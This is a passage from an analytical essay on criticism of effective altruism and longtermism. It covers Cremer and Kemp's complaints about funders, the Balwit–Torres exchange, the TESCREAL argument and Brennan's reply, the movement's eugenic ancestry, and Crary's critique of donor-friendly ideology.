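A commenter called Rubi had a simpler explanation for the hostility, that Cremer and Kemp had argued poorly. Rubi said they tried to cover too much and often made claims without answering obvious objections. Rubi also asked what "tried to prevent" publication meant, whether the threat to funding was real or imagined, and whether any of the people criticised had retaliated. Cremer and Kemp's post gives too little detail to settle these questions.

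Cremer and Kemp replied that they had meant to list open questions, not to argue for one side of each. They also complained of a double standard. They said reviewers had demanded a great deal of evidence for the case for democracy, while effective altruists had widely adopted the idea of speeding up protective technologies and slowing down dangerous ones (differential technological development) despite almost no peer-reviewed research behind it.

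If the double standard is real, it is more damaging than the lost friendships, because people who demand strong evidence only for unwelcome claims will end up believing welcome ones whether or not they are true. But the evidence for it is the impression of two writers whose own paper was under review, and most writers think their reviewers are too strict.

The commenters also disagreed about what funders owe to critics. Rubi argued that funders had a responsibility to limit the reach of wrong arguments that would do harm if people believed them. Others found this alarming and wanted people to answer bad ideas instead of suppressing them, though one made an exception for information that would help someone build a biological weapon. Another commenter pointed out that an animal rights charity can reasonably prefer applicants who care about animals.

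One commenter argued that repeated rejection would be stronger evidence of poor work if there were more funders and they relied less on each other's judgement. If one large funder turns a critic down, nobody can easily tell whether it objected to the quality of the work or its conclusion. Ten funders with different outlooks are less likely to share the same prejudice.

Fear can also silence people even when no funder would punish them. If a young researcher would keep quiet whether or not she saw a serious flaw, her silence isn't evidence either way. A lack of public objections from insiders therefore doesn't show that they have none.

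### Torres and Balwit

The same month, Avital Balwit, a researcher at FHI, replied at length to two of Émile Torres's essays. In *Response to recent criticisms of longtermism*, Balwit (2021) accuses Torres of misrepresenting longtermism, partly by quoting selectively. For example, Torres had quoted Bostrom as saying that reducing existential risk should be "priority number one, two, three and four". Bostrom's original sentence begins by limiting this claim to "standard utilitarians".

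Torres replied that Balwit had a conflict of interest because she was defending her boss. Torres argued that effective altruists decide whom to fund partly by whether applicants share their views, so critics of the basic framework don't get grants and people who have grants stay quiet. Torres also reported losing three collaborators because they feared what their colleagues would do, not because they disagreed. Torres first claimed that a forum post like Balwit's could win a prize of up to $500, then corrected this after learning that the prizes had ended.

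Balwit's job is a reason not to treat her support for Bostrom as independent evidence, since an employee might defend him whether or not he was right. But her conflict of interest has no bearing on the fact that Bostrom's paper contains the words about utilitarians, which anyone can confirm by reading it.

Torres had a better answer: the essays criticised a view Bostrom had set out, not Bostrom himself. That is a reasonable way to discuss philosophy, but the missing words still matter, because without them Bostrom seems to be telling everyone what to do rather than saying what follows from a moral theory.

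Other longtermists conceded more to Torres than Balwit did. *Response to Torres' 'The Case Against Longtermism'* accepts many of the criticisms of Bostrom but argues that Ord's, Greaves's and MacAskill's versions of longtermism avoid them. *Remarks about longtermism inspired by Torres* objects that Torres confuses longtermism with technological utopianism, but admits that some early supporters of longtermism may have overemphasized the utopian part. Both appeared on the movement's own forum, so members could publicly agree with Torres on at least some points.

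### Paying for criticism

Torres also predicted, wrongly, that effective altruists would never fund their critics. GPI employed Thorstad, and the Survival and Flourishing Fund helped pay for one of his critical papers. In 2022 effective altruists held a contest with $100,000 in prizes for criticism of the movement. In 2023 researchers in the field published their statement calling for more pluralism.

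Thorstad's job is the strongest of these examples because his papers attack a central argument for longtermism. The contest's top prizes went to essays about a charity evaluator's cost-effectiveness model and a forecast of when AI would transform the economy. People who reward such work may be less receptive to attacks on their moral outlook. The statement on pluralism shows that researchers were willing to ask for change in public, but not that funders acted on it.

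None of this shows how criticism affects a typical grant application. We can count the critics who published, but not those who gave up or never applied. Researchers could measure the effect by giving grant assessors versions of the same proposal with different preliminary conclusions and comparing the scores, much as Huber and colleagues measured the effect of a famous author's name. Without such a study, we can't tell whether there is a bias from a few critics who were treated well or a few who were frightened.

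Funders may also tolerate criticism without acting on it. In *Is There Actually a Standard or Convincing Response to David Thorstad's Criticisms*, Mathers (2025) asked whether any leading organisation or longtermist had answered Thorstad's arguments about the size of the future. He noted that the careers organisation 80,000 Hours had put nearly all its effort into AI risk, partly for longtermist reasons. Open Philanthropy was also spending heavily on projects that were arguably among the best uses of money only if longtermism was true. Both organisations may have had good replies that they never published. But paying for criticism without answering it shows little about whether the criticism could have changed the funder's views.

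### The TESCREAL argument

Gebru and Torres look further back, to the field's intellectual ancestors. They use the acronym TESCREAL for transhumanism, extropianism, singularitarianism, cosmism, rationalism, effective altruism and longtermism. Extropians and cosmists hope that humans will spread into space and become, or create, very different kinds of minds. Singularitarians expect people to build a superhuman intelligence fairly soon. Rationalists, in this context, are an online community devoted to better reasoning.

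In their 2024 article in *First Monday*, Gebru and Torres trace much of the motivation for companies to build artificial general intelligence to the Anglo-American eugenics movement, according to *The TESCREAL Bundle* on the website of DAIR, Gebru's research institute. Jaiswal's *The TESCREAL Bundle* (2025) summarises the two waves in their history. Eugenicists of the early twentieth century wanted to improve the population by controlling who had children, while those of the later wave hoped to improve people with genetic engineering and other new technologies.

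The historical links between these movements are real, but they don't show that the movements' members believe the same things. The biologist Julian Huxley popularised the word "transhumanism" in 1957 and soon afterwards became president of Britain's Eugenics Society. Bostrom helped to found the World Transhumanist Association in 1998, and his 2002 essay appeared in a journal that had begun as the *Journal of Transhumanism*. Globaia, an organisation that has published a guide to the article, cautions that not everyone associated with these ideologies holds all the views the article describes, and that many people who work on AI don't know how close they are to those ideologies.

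In *The “TESCREAL” Bungle*, Ozy Brennan says that Torres often forgets how much the people labelled TESCREAL differ. Brennan points out that the label covers both Eliezer Yudkowsky, who wants to pause AI research indefinitely, and the investor Marc Andreessen, who thinks people who delay AI will be responsible for deaths it could have prevented. Many effective altruists who fear AI aren't transhumanists.

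Brennan does think the label can help outsiders find assumptions that people who disagree with each other don't think to defend. Yudkowsky and Andreessen, for example, both assume that human minds aren't unique, that the future will soon become very strange, and that intelligent beings descended from us should spread to other stars. An outsider would notice these shared beliefs, just as a medieval peasant would notice that Republicans and Democrats both believe in elections. But outsiders can't use the label to predict what a particular person believes.

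Brennan is less convincing on what the dispute is about. At one point Brennan attributes it to facts, because someone who expects AI to cause extinction within 30 years will worry about that more than about climate change, and "the philosophy doesn't really enter into it". Brennan later contradicts this by calling the dispute "entirely and exclusively about what the utopia ought to look like". The case for protecting living people from a likely disaster does depend mostly on facts, but the claim that a permanent technological plateau would be a catastrophe depends on what kind of future someone wants.

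### Does the ancestry matter?

Eugenicists also helped found modern statistics. Francis Galton, who coined the word "eugenics", developed the idea of correlation while studying heredity. Karl Pearson and Ronald Fisher, who built much of the subject after him, were eugenicists too. A doctor can still use a correlation to find out whether a drug works, because mathematicians can check the method without relying on Galton's beliefs about breeding.

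Huxley's politics don't affect the facts that arguments about existential risk depend on, such as how often asteroids hit the Earth or whether an AI system will resist being switched off. Even if someone became interested in AI because she hoped to become posthuman, other people can test her claims about it.

The transhumanist ancestry matters more for moral premises that depend on intuition. A transhumanist may find it obvious that a billion comfortable years without new inventions would be a tragedy. If years among other transhumanists would have made this seem obvious to him whether or not it was true, his intuition is weak evidence, and he needs an argument that people outside his circle can assess. The same is true of someone who finds the idea absurd only because all her friends do.

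Critics can object to a moral argument without appealing to its origins, as they did with a passage in Beckstead's thesis. Beckstead suggested that saving a life in a rich country might be substantially more important for humanity's future than saving one in a poor country, because people in rich countries are more innovative and productive. Torres argued that someone could use this to support white supremacy, and Crary counts it as part of a racist strain in longtermism. Beckstead later added a note saying that lives in rich countries aren't intrinsically more valuable and that public health work should generally put worse-off countries first. Balwit adds that Beckstead's conclusion held only if all else was equal, whereas donations achieve more in poor countries.

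Under the suggestion, the importance of saving people depends partly on how useful they are to later generations. Someone who finds that repugnant has a reason to doubt a theory that leads to it, even if the theory's history is spotless. Torres also advised readers to ask a professor who studies white supremacy about the passage. Such a professor may well understand it better than most people, but specialists in a danger are often quick to see it, including both scholars of racism and people at a conference on global catastrophes.

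### An ideology that suits its donors

Crary argues that longtermism has succeeded because it is compatible with the economic arrangements that made its donors rich, not because its moral theory is good. She says it lets them see themselves as the people who will save the world instead of asking whether their wealth is part of the problem. She adds that large private foundations shape public life with little accountability, and that their tax exemptions use money voters could otherwise have decided how to spend. She says her objections aren't fundamentally about longtermism having been invented by white men at an elite university.

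Her explanation is a good reason not to treat the donors' enthusiasm as evidence, since rich people would probably welcome a doctrine that didn't threaten their wealth whether or not it was true. But funding malaria nets doesn't threaten their wealth either, so her explanation can't fully account for why some of them took up AI. And some people who fear extinction want policies that would cost technology investors a great deal, such as the indefinite pause Yudkowsky proposes.

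Crary also objects to the moral theory itself. She thinks longtermists try to measure well-being from a detached viewpoint and so miss injustices that we can understand only through their history. Suppose two villages are equally poor, but one is poor because a mining company stole its land. If we only add up well-being, we may treat the villages alike, although one has a claim to get its land back.

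That is a strong objection to using such sums for every moral question. It matters for climate change, where the people who suffer most have often done least to cause the harm. It is much weaker against efforts to stop an engineered virus that would kill people in both villages.

Crary complains that Ord and MacAskill consider only climate measures that fit the existing economy, such as clean energy, geoengineering and international agreements to cut emissions. She thinks meaningful action will also require new values and substantial social change. She may be right, and the donors' interests might help explain why longtermists have given this possibility so little attention. But to find out whether social change would cut emissions faster than cheap solar power, we would have to compare what each has achieved and could achieve.
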